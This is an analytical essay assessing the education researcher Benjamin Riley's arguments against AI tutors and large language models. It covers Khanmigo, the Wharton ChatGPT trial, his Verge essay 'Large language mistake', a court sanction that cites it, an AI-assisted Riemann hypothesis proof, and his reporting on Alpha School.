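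An adult who knows algebra can ignore such hints, but an eighth-grader new to the subject might abandon a correct method. Riley called this "anti-learning" because the chatbot was correcting errors the student had not made. He borrowed Marcus's description of generative AI as "frequently wrong, never in doubt" and said he could hardly imagine a worse quality in an educator.

He expected enthusiasts to accuse him of choosing an unusually bad example. He said Khanmigo often struggled with simple maths when he used it, but conceded that nobody had good data on how often this happened, so both sides were "arguing in the dark". One chat shows that the failure could happen, but not how many students would encounter it or whether they would learn less than they would have with no tutor.

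Khan Academy answered a question from The 74 about errors by sending links to two of its blog posts. In one, it said that Khanmigo "occasionally makes mistakes, which we expected". The organisation also pointed out that Khanmigo now used a calculator for numerical problems instead of relying on the language model's predictions. It gave no error rate, but the calculator did address part of the complaint. Riley had inferred what a tutoring product could do from how an LLM works, but a company can combine an LLM with other software. A calculator would confirm that 2 + 2.5 is 4.5, though it would not help a student who gets the sum right without understanding why she is adding 2 to both sides.

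### What a teacher knows about a student

Riley thought the worst thing about his exchange with Khanmigo was that it only looked like a conversation. He was giving reasons, while Khanmigo was generating text in response to his prompts, without any understanding of what he was thinking.

Cognitive scientists call the missing ability theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to oneself and others. A teacher uses it constantly to guess which misconception produced a wrong answer, work out what the student already knows, and pick the next question accordingly. Riley cited emerging research that people develop this ability through conversation and cooperation. This fitted his existing view of learning, which he had called "a social endeavor" in 2022 when he announced that he would leave Deans for Impact. It also gave him a reason for his 2016 claim that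 no algorithm was close to judging what a student had learned.

Riley described an LLM as a next-word prediction engine and concluded that nothing of this kind could form a robust theory of a student's mind. He supported this conclusion with one conversation and an argument about how LLMs work. He may have been right about the Khanmigo of early 2024, but his conclusion does not follow from his description, because having some representation of what confuses a student helps to predict what she will write next. Researchers could test whether a given model has a representation good enough for teaching by giving the AI tutor a series of wrong answers and comparing how often it and human teachers find the misconception behind them.

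He also thought a chatbot would be too patient to tutor well. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had praised the idea of an infinitely patient teacher, but Riley told The 74 that students need, in a sense, an impatient one, who pushes their thinking and builds their knowledge where it is thin. This repeated his 2014 argument about pace, since a tutor that waits forever lets the student set the pace. His criticism was reasonable for the chatbots then on sale, but it is less convincing as a claim about what software can ever do, because a developer can program a tutor to push students.

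Riley saw AI tutoring as a revival of personalised learning. He said that those who had promoted personalised learning ten years earlier had not asked for chatbots, and were now fitting the latest technology to a vision they already held. He pointed to AltSchool, a well-funded venture that had collapsed, and predicted that the vision would fail again for the same reasons. But companies fail for many reasons, and AltSchool's collapse is weak evidence of whether its students learned.

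### The students most likely to let a chatbot think for them

Greg Toppo, interviewing Riley for The 74, asked whether rich children would end up with human tutors and everyone else with an LLM. Riley worried instead about students who lack background knowledge. He had argued in 2014 that they eventually give up on school, and he now added that they tend to go on to have less money, worse health and shorter lives. He expected a device that relieves the strain of thinking to appeal to these students most, especially when they have to write. They would use it, learn less and fall further behind. Children who already do well often enjoy thinking, he said, and would be less inclined to hand it over. Equal access to the same chatbot could therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

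The reasoning is plausible even if the chatbot makes no mistakes. But the evidence Riley called "overwhelming" concerned what happens to people who do badly at school. He had no comparable evidence that weaker students rely on chatbots more, or are harmed more by relying on them. Successful students may not resist chatbots either, since a student who enjoys history may still want to get her chemistry homework done quickly.

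Some evidence supported the more basic claim that relying on a chatbot reduces learning. In an Education Week interview, *Don't Buy the AI Hype, Learning Expert Warns* (Langreo, 2024), Riley cited a randomised trial by researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. High-school students who used ChatGPT in maths learned less than classmates without access to it. He called the result "completely predictable" because the tool "automates cognition" and students learn less when they think less.

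Riley left out another group of students in the trial, who used a version of the chatbot that the researchers had set up to give hints and withhold answers. On the later exam, these students did about as well as those who had no chatbot. The trial therefore supports Riley's warning about an ordinary chatbot that supplies answers on request, but not his statement in the same interview that AI tutors are "absolutely not going to be effective". It also did not show that the hint-giving version improved exam results.

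Riley also compared educational technology with medicine, as he had in his 2014 memo, but this time he emphasised testing. He told The 74 that society doesn't let people release a drug and wait to see what happens, and that it had learned about the effects of phones and social media in schools only years after they arrived. He did not call for an equivalent of drug trials. He thought conventional research was too slow to keep up with generative AI and wanted a quicker source of evidence, but didn't say what it might be.

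### *Education Hazards of Generative AI*

Cognitive Resonance issued its first publication, *Education Hazards of Generative AI* (Riley and Bruno, 2024), on 7 August 2024. The guide aims to explain how LLMs work and what that means for teachers, school leaders and parents. Paul Bruno, who had helped write *The Science of Learning* in 2015, was by then an education policy scholar at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Daniel Willingham was among the 13 named people who commented on drafts. By 2026, people had downloaded the guide more than 25,000 times, according to Cognitive Resonance.

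Each of its four sections answers a question, Toppo (2024) reports in *Is AI in schools promising or overhyped?*. Riley and Bruno denied that LLMs learn as people do, and their answer to whether LLMs can reason was "Not like humans." They also denied that AI has made school content out of date, and said nobody knows whether LLMs will one day be smarter than people.

The answer about content is closest to Riley's earlier work. He and Bruno wrote that students need a broad base of knowledge "in their heads" to learn new ideas and find their way in the world. Riley made the same argument in 2014 when he objected to relying on Google for facts.

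On lesson planning, Riley and Bruno warned that an LLM may not sequence lessons in a way that builds knowledge effectively. Much of the teaching material online is poor, and developers probably train their models on it. The more complex the topic, the greater the risk of material that sounds right but is false. They advised teachers to give the model examples of high-quality content to imitate. On tutoring, they wrote that LLMs learn from their training data, not from their interactions with students, so they may fail to adapt to individual students.

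Riley accepted some uses of LLMs. He told Langreo that he didn't object to a teacher asking for a 60-minute lesson plan and then deciding how much to keep. He also thought LLMs were suited to making materials for students who are still learning English, because they are good at translation. He mentioned scheduling and grades to Toppo. His position on checking was a little awkward, though. The lesson plan is acceptable because an experienced teacher will catch its mistakes, yet when companies said that teachers should double-check a chatbot's output, Riley asked who had the time. On the My EdTech Life podcast, he settled for advising teachers to be selective about when they use LLMs.

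He was wary of "AI literacy" for a similar reason. Many AI literacy courses taught people to write better prompts, and he suspected some of their organisers of promoting AI. He wanted people to understand why a fluent answer may be false, and how the technology harms the environment and reproduces biases. When people argued that students will need AI at work, he replied that the computer had also been a huge development, and schools still spent little time teaching children to use one.

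Riley and Bruno noted that companies kept updating LLMs, and parts of their technical account are now out of date. So are the claims Riley made in interviews that year, which were often blunter. He told Langreo that an LLM works "purely by statistical correlations" between words and is "not reasoning". This was incomplete even then, because developers had already trained chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. The release probably prompted a post listed in the newsletter's archive soon after the guide, "The new version of ChatGPT might be a big deal". By December 2026, the leading models were solving research problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve. It no longer makes sense to say that LLMs cannot reason if that means they cannot solve problems that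 require reasoning. The guide's wording, "Not like humans", is more careful and may still be true.

The trouble with school algebra has also gone, at least in the leading models. False statements are less frequent but still a problem, so the advice to check still applies. The claim about tutoring is partly right, because using a chatbot does not ordinarily change the underlying model. But that was always a weak reason to think an LLM could not adapt to a student, since the model can draw on everything the student has written earlier in the conversation. It is weaker now that many chatbots keep notes from one conversation to the next.

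None of this affects the claims about students. If learning takes effort, it does so however good the chatbot is. Progress in AI has both weakened and strengthened Riley's case, because a chatbot that rarely makes mistakes is a safer tutor than the one he tested but also makes it easier for students to avoid doing their homework.

### Robin Lake and the "destined to fail" headline

Riley's main debating opponent that summer was Robin Lake, director of the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), a think tank at Arizona State University. The two had disagreed politely in their newsletters before CRPE published a report on AI on the same day as *Education Hazards*. Toppo covered the two publications together and interviewed Riley and Lake.

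Lake's centre had gathered more than 60 public and private officials in April to discuss what schools should do about AI. Its report described AI as a disruptive force that could still do good if educators took charge of it. The centre wanted one organisation to tell companies what school districts need, because 18,000 districts asking for different things would get bad products. It also worried about who was being left out, as suburban districts were more than twice as likely as urban or rural ones to train their teachers in AI. Lake praised Indiana for paying districts to experiment, including with AI tutoring, but wanted states to set limits. Los Angeles had just taken a $6 million chatbot offline after the company that built it lost its chief executive and most of its staff. "You can’t eliminate all risk", Lake told Toppo, but states could make experiments safer.

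Riley questioned whether anyone knew that AI improved learning, and said that Lake could not have the evidence because the technology was too new. He also denied that AI's spread through schools was inevitable, or even clearly desirable. He conceded that everyone would probably use it for something, but perhaps not for anything central to education.

On the evidence available in August 2024, Riley was right. The most moving testimony at Lake's meeting came from Irhum Shafkat, a university student who had grown up in Bangladesh and said that Khan Academy had changed his life. But he was describing his experience before Khan Academy invested heavily in AI, so his story is not evidence for chatbots. Lake had the better answer about what to do next. She wanted districts to share data with researchers to find out what works. Somebody has to try the tools in schools before there is any data to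 share, so Riley's advice to wait for evidence depends on other people producing it. The two also agreed more about particular uses than their reports suggested, since both saw promise in translation for English learners.

They still differed on motivation. Riley expected AI to tempt the least motivated students to stop thinking. In December 2024, CRPE published a newsletter asking whether AI could help motivate them.

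Some of the attention Riley received that summer came from a headline he disliked. The 74 had titled his interview "AI is Another Ed Tech Promise Destined to Fail", and LA School Report reprinted it on 18 July. His newsletter soon carried a post called "AI is not doomed to fail in education". He had told Toppo that the vision of personalised learning "will fail again", but in the same interview he called LLMs a remarkable achievement that could be very useful for certain purposes. He said he was not "a Luddite who thinks that we need to burn this all down" and was trying to occupy a middle ground. By August 2025 he had left that middle ground, telling readers of his mailbag that he was working to prevent AI from becoming commonplace in schools.

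## Public arguments and their reception, 2025 to 2026

Riley was already writing about AI outside schools in 2024. In *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, Riley (2024) answered an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude. Amodei had imagined a "powerful AI" smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, able to run as millions of copies and to prove unsolved mathematical theorems. Riley's response was sarcastic ("Wow!"). Two months earlier, in *Education Hazards of Generative AI*, he had calmly said that nobody knew whether LLMs would become smarter than people.

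In spring 2025 Riley's criticism became openly political. On 28 April he published "Battle lines being drawn", billed as a roll call of people in American education "aligning with technofascism". "AI will not revolutionize education" followed on 9 May. In its subtitle, he wrote that AI was fuelling another revolution already under way. Later that month he asked why so many studies of AI were "shady", and in June he wrote about how chatbots might affect people with mental health problems. On 1 July he told readers to "Adopt the adversarial attitude toward AI", arguing that focusing on LLMs' failures is not cherry-picking.

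He was partly right about that. One clear failure is enough to refute a claim that a system is reliable, and it may reveal something about how the system works. But a school can't tell from one failure how often the system fails, as Riley had conceded when he wrote about Khanmigo. The political objection is separate, since a chatbot could teach algebra well and still enrich people whose politics he detests. When he appeared on The ERRR Podcast, an education programme, the host warned listeners that the episode ranged much more widely than usual because of the state of global politics.

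### "Large language mistake"

Riley reached his widest audience with an argument that had nothing to do with schools. In November 2025 the technology site The Verge published his essay "Large language mistake". He began with promises of superintelligence, or something close to it, from Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and asked whether anyone should believe them. His main argument has four steps:

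1. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products are mostly LLMs, which find correlations between fragments of words in a vast body of text and predict what should come next.
2. Human thinking is largely independent of language.
3. People use language mainly to share their thoughts.
4. So there is little reason to expect that better models of language will produce an intelligence equal to ours, let alone superior.

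His source for the neuroscience was "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought", a 2024 article in *Nature* by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson. Some of their evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are active. The network that handles language is distinct from the networks people use to solve maths problems and to work out what someone else is thinking.

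A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task without showing that the task requires it, so studies of people who have lost language through brain damage provide stronger evidence. Many with severe impairments can still do mathematics, follow nonverbal instructions, understand other people's motives and reason about logic and causes. Riley added that babies explore and experiment long before they can talk. Fedorenko and her colleagues also pointed out that the world's languages are all easy to produce and learn and can be understood despite noise, as one would expect of a code for communication.

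This part of the essay is sound, but the patients lost language as adults, after they had already learned a great deal through it. Their cases show that thought can continue without language, but not how much language helped it develop. Riley allowed for this, writing that language improves human cognition without creating it.

He also anticipated the reply that a machine might become intelligent in its own way, as chess programs did at chess. He answered "Maybe!" but saw no obvious reason why training on text should lead to general intelligence, since people know many things they cannot easily put into words, such as how to ride a bike. He noted that Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had just left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world. A group of prominent figures, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had proposed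 measuring general intelligence across ten abilities, from reasoning to vision. Riley preferred this to collecting more data, but doubted that intelligence was the sum of separate abilities.

His last argument was about discovery. He drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Richard Rorty to argue that great advances begin when people grow dissatisfied with the existing way of describing the world. An AI, he argued, has no apparent reason to become dissatisfied with its training data. It might remix what people already know, but it would remain "a dead-metaphor machine", and humans would continue to lead changes in how we understand the world.

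### From brains to machines

The argument goes wrong when it moves from the human brain to the trained network. In *The Larger Language Mistake*, the pseudonymous Substack writer rollofthedice2 accepted the findings about brains but noticed that Fedorenko and her colleagues also wrote that language "reflects" human thought. A reflection has to preserve something of what it reflects. Even if the brain handles language and reasoning in different places, the sentences people write will still carry the results of their reasoning.

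Riley's own algebra problem illustrates the objection. Suppose an LLM is trained on thousands of problems about pens and crayons, each with different prices. It cannot memorise an answer to every version, so it will predict the next word more accurately if it develops some internal procedure for doing the sum. Researchers have to examine and test the network to find out whether it has done so and how widely the procedure applies, because brain scans and studies of patients cannot show this. Riley's neuroscience therefore cannot rule out that LLMs reason, although the objection does not prove that they do.

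Riley also argued that a person without language can still think and fall in love, while an LLM without language is "literally nothing at all". The user rollofthedice2 replied that a brain without neural activity has nothing left either. Riley's comparison describes what an LLM is made from and gives very little evidence about what it can do.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. The writer gave Claude a parody of a scientific paper in which every word of the text is "chicken", and Claude worked out from the remaining structure that the original subject was probably image or video compression. But the parody is famous enough that Claude may have seen discussions of it in training. The writer also argued that a detailed enough description of cycling would let a reader infer what riding a bike involves. Perhaps it would, but the reader might still be unable to ride one.

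The first step of Riley's argument was also out of date. By 2025 developers were training their models to predict text and also rewarding them for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Such training can reward a model for using a method that nobody has written down, so the model need not stay, as Riley put it, "forever trapped in the vocabulary" of its data.

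Part of the dispute is about what words like "thinking" mean. Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, summarises a *New Yorker* essay in which James Somers defined thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen, and found that LLMs do something similar. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes a *Nature* commentary that declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived because LLMs perform well enough across enough fields. One can reasonably reserve the word "thinking" for what human brains do, but the executives Riley set out to refute were predicting what their machines would achieve, and performance is the right test of those predictions.

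Riley answered his critics in a later post, which rollofthedice2 quotes at length. He called those who believe that written language encodes thought "wing flappers", and repeated that much knowledge lies outside language. He added that because intelligence is a fuzzy concept, the human brain remains the best baseline for it, especially as artificial neural networks began as attempts to model the brain. He then restated his claim as a "stake in the ground" that more linguistic data would not be enough to deliver "omniscient robots". This is much easier to defend than his essay's claim that LLMs do not think or reason "no matter how many data centers we build".

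### Headlines and a court order

News sites made the essay sound more certain than it was. Riley had written that there was "little reason to believe" in the promised intelligence, but Futurism titled its article *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* and introduced him as an expert. On the technology forum Slashdot, a thread headed *'AI Can't Think'* drew 289 comments.

Riley was delighted by praise from LeCun and from Alison Gopnik, a cognitive scientist whom he had quoted on babies. LeCun shared Riley's conclusion. In a *New York Times* article excerpted in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), LeCun predicted that the industry would reach a dead end because LLMs "can get only so powerful". But a researcher can believe that machines need a model of the physical world without accepting Riley's inference from brain scans,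 so LeCun's agreement lends that inference little support.

The essay also came up in a federal court case, *Jarrus v. Governor*, in which Judge F. Kay Behm of the Eastern District of Michigan ruled on 2 December 2025. Michael Jarrus and his mother had filed objections written with ChatGPT, including one to a magistrate judge's earlier warning about using AI. They had left in a chatbot's phrase introducing a "revised Paragraph 2". The filing cited real cases but misdescribed what the courts had held. Behm fined them $300 each for three such citations, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025).

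Behm thought these errors especially dangerous because a lawyer or judge who recognises a real case may assume that the description is right. A person who overstates a ruling might at least have reasoned towards a new application of it, but an LLM, in Behm's view, "does not reason in the way a litigant must". Here the judge quoted Riley's distinction between imitating communication and "the separate and distinct cognitive process of thinking and reasoning". In *Large language mistake, legal edition* (2025), The Verge reproduced the passage with its citation to Riley, congratulated him and said that the judge had used the essay to justify the sanctions. This slightly overstates the essay's role. It helped Behm explain why the errors mattered, but the false descriptions and the earlier warning would have justified a fine without it. The court also had no reason to examine the neuroscience.

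### The Riemann hypothesis

Riley's forecast about discovery faced a severe test within a year. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede list earlier results from that year: an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and hundreds of answers to open questions in October.

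Alpöge began work on the proof in an easier setting and steered it towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Few people had expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had still put the date at 2035.

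One item in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which Riley had mocked in 2024, has therefore come true. It is also hard to maintain that AI can only remix and recycle. Even if the proof is an elaborate remix of existing mathematics, remixing was enough to settle the most famous open problem in the subject, so being limited to remixing is no longer an important constraint. rollofthedice2 had made a similar point about Einstein, whose theory of relativity drew on Mach, Maxwell, Lorentz and Poincaré.

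Riley has a better defence in Kuhn, who held that most science consists of solving puzzles within an accepted framework. Proving an old conjecture is that kind of work. Riley had said that AI would not overturn frameworks, and the proof does not show that it can. A person also chose the problem and steered the search, so any dissatisfaction the work required may have been Alpöge's. These points defend part of Riley's forecast, but they also suggest that an AI may not need to feel dissatisfied if it works with someone who does.

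Riley's phrase about "transforming our understanding" also has some merit. The proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checked code that nobody has read through. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof ought to give people insight, which this one does not. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a theorem is true. But the hypothesis is now known to be true, and the gap in understanding may be temporary, since the mathematician Terence Tao has urged his colleagues to put more effort into digesting proofs, which would turn a result like this one into something people can understand.

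Riley could also point out that Claude was no longer a product of text prediction alone, so its success does not show that more text would have been enough. That would support the modest claim he made to his critics, but not the essay, in which he named Claude among the systems that only imitate communication. Riley does not appear to have commented publicly on the proof by early December 2026.

Riley says that LLMs give us little reason to expect superintelligence and that the executives who promise it are selling "speculative science fiction", but he did not say that it was impossible. He did not discuss in the Verge essay whether AI could cause human extinction. He distanced himself in 2024 from people who expect that outcome, but otherwise does not seem to have published a view on it.

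### Alpha School

In the autumn of 2026 Riley returned to schools with an investigation of Alpha School, a network of private schools. *The Emperor's New School* (Learning and the Brain) describes how its students spend two hours a day on required academic work, much of it with software, and the rest of the day on other projects. Adults called "guides" replace conventional teachers. In *SPECIAL REPORT*, Riley (2026) said that he had paid the network little attention because it was small and charged about $50,000 a year. Then friends began sending him Twitter posts by its students.

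He concluded from those posts that new high-school students were going through an eight-week "boot camp" in which they had to gain at least 100 Twitter followers. Students also described watching recorded criticism from their parents, in front of classmates, while a monitor tracked their heart rates. To pass, they had to stay within 10 per cent of their normal rate. Many of the posts seemed to be at least partly AI-generated, which made them less reliable as evidence, though several students described the same exercises.

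Alpha had given Riley no account of the boot camp when he asked for comment, but on the day he published, its co-founder MacKenzie Price posted a link to a website about the camp. Riley (2026), in *FOLLOW-UP REPORT*, took this as indirect confirmation of everything he had written. By 20 October he had published seven reports, which he lists in *Index to The Alpha File* (2026). The gravest allegations concern a "Survival Challenge" in the Texas wilderness. Riley reported that one student suffered a concussion there and that staff confiscated medical supplies, including epi-pens. The index also includes an interview with a former student who mostly liked the school. Alpha's supporters attacked Riley's conduct, and his lawyers demanded that Alpha's employees stop defaming him.

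The allegations are serious but have little to do with AI. Alpha's academic results are more relevant to Riley's older arguments. The network advertises "2x" learning, meaning that students learn twice as fast as usual. On 23 October Dana Goldstein of *The New York Times* reported on test data the school had given her, and Riley discussed her findings the same day in *The future of education isn’t here* (2026). Only 42 per cent of students had progressed twice as fast in both maths and reading. About a fifth of the network's private-school students had begun the year at or below the national midpoint in maths, and 37 per cent of that group met the promised rate by winter.

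Riley called the advertised claim false, and it plainly is false as a promise to every child. He added that test scores measure learning only roughly, particularly when students hurry through the software to earn points they can spend. His post includes no reply from the school to the figures.

The figures are less damning than he suggested. If the tests are sound, a school where two students in five double the usual progress in both subjects might be doing rather well. But it is hard to know what to compare it with. Scores over a few months are noisy, so some students at any school will appear to have doubled their progress. Alpha's families are also unusual. Justin Reich of MIT, whom Daniel (2026) quotes in *‘What if I told you this school had no teachers?’*, thinks the fair comparison is with other elite private schools. The 37 per cent figure fits Riley's long-standing fear that software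 serves weaker students worst, but it can't show that he is right, because the 42 per cent figure counts only students who doubled their progress in two subjects.

Even a fair comparison would not isolate the effect of Alpha's software. One parent, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, reported that the family's children were mastering material about three times faster than others their age, but thought that the guides were very important and that much of the success came from the school's incentives and culture. If so, Alpha's results, good or bad, are a poor test of AI teaching.

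Research on AI in other schools was thin too. A post apparently by Riley, republished by the National Education Policy Center, recommended a Stanford review as proof of a "complete lack" of empirical research supporting AI in education. The reviewers, who had more than 800 papers to draw on in October 2025, made the milder claim that research on the effects in schools was "extremely limited".

That supports Riley's complaint about the lack of good evidence. But a shortage of research cannot show that AI tutors fail, so it does not support his unqualified claim in 2024 that they would not be effective.
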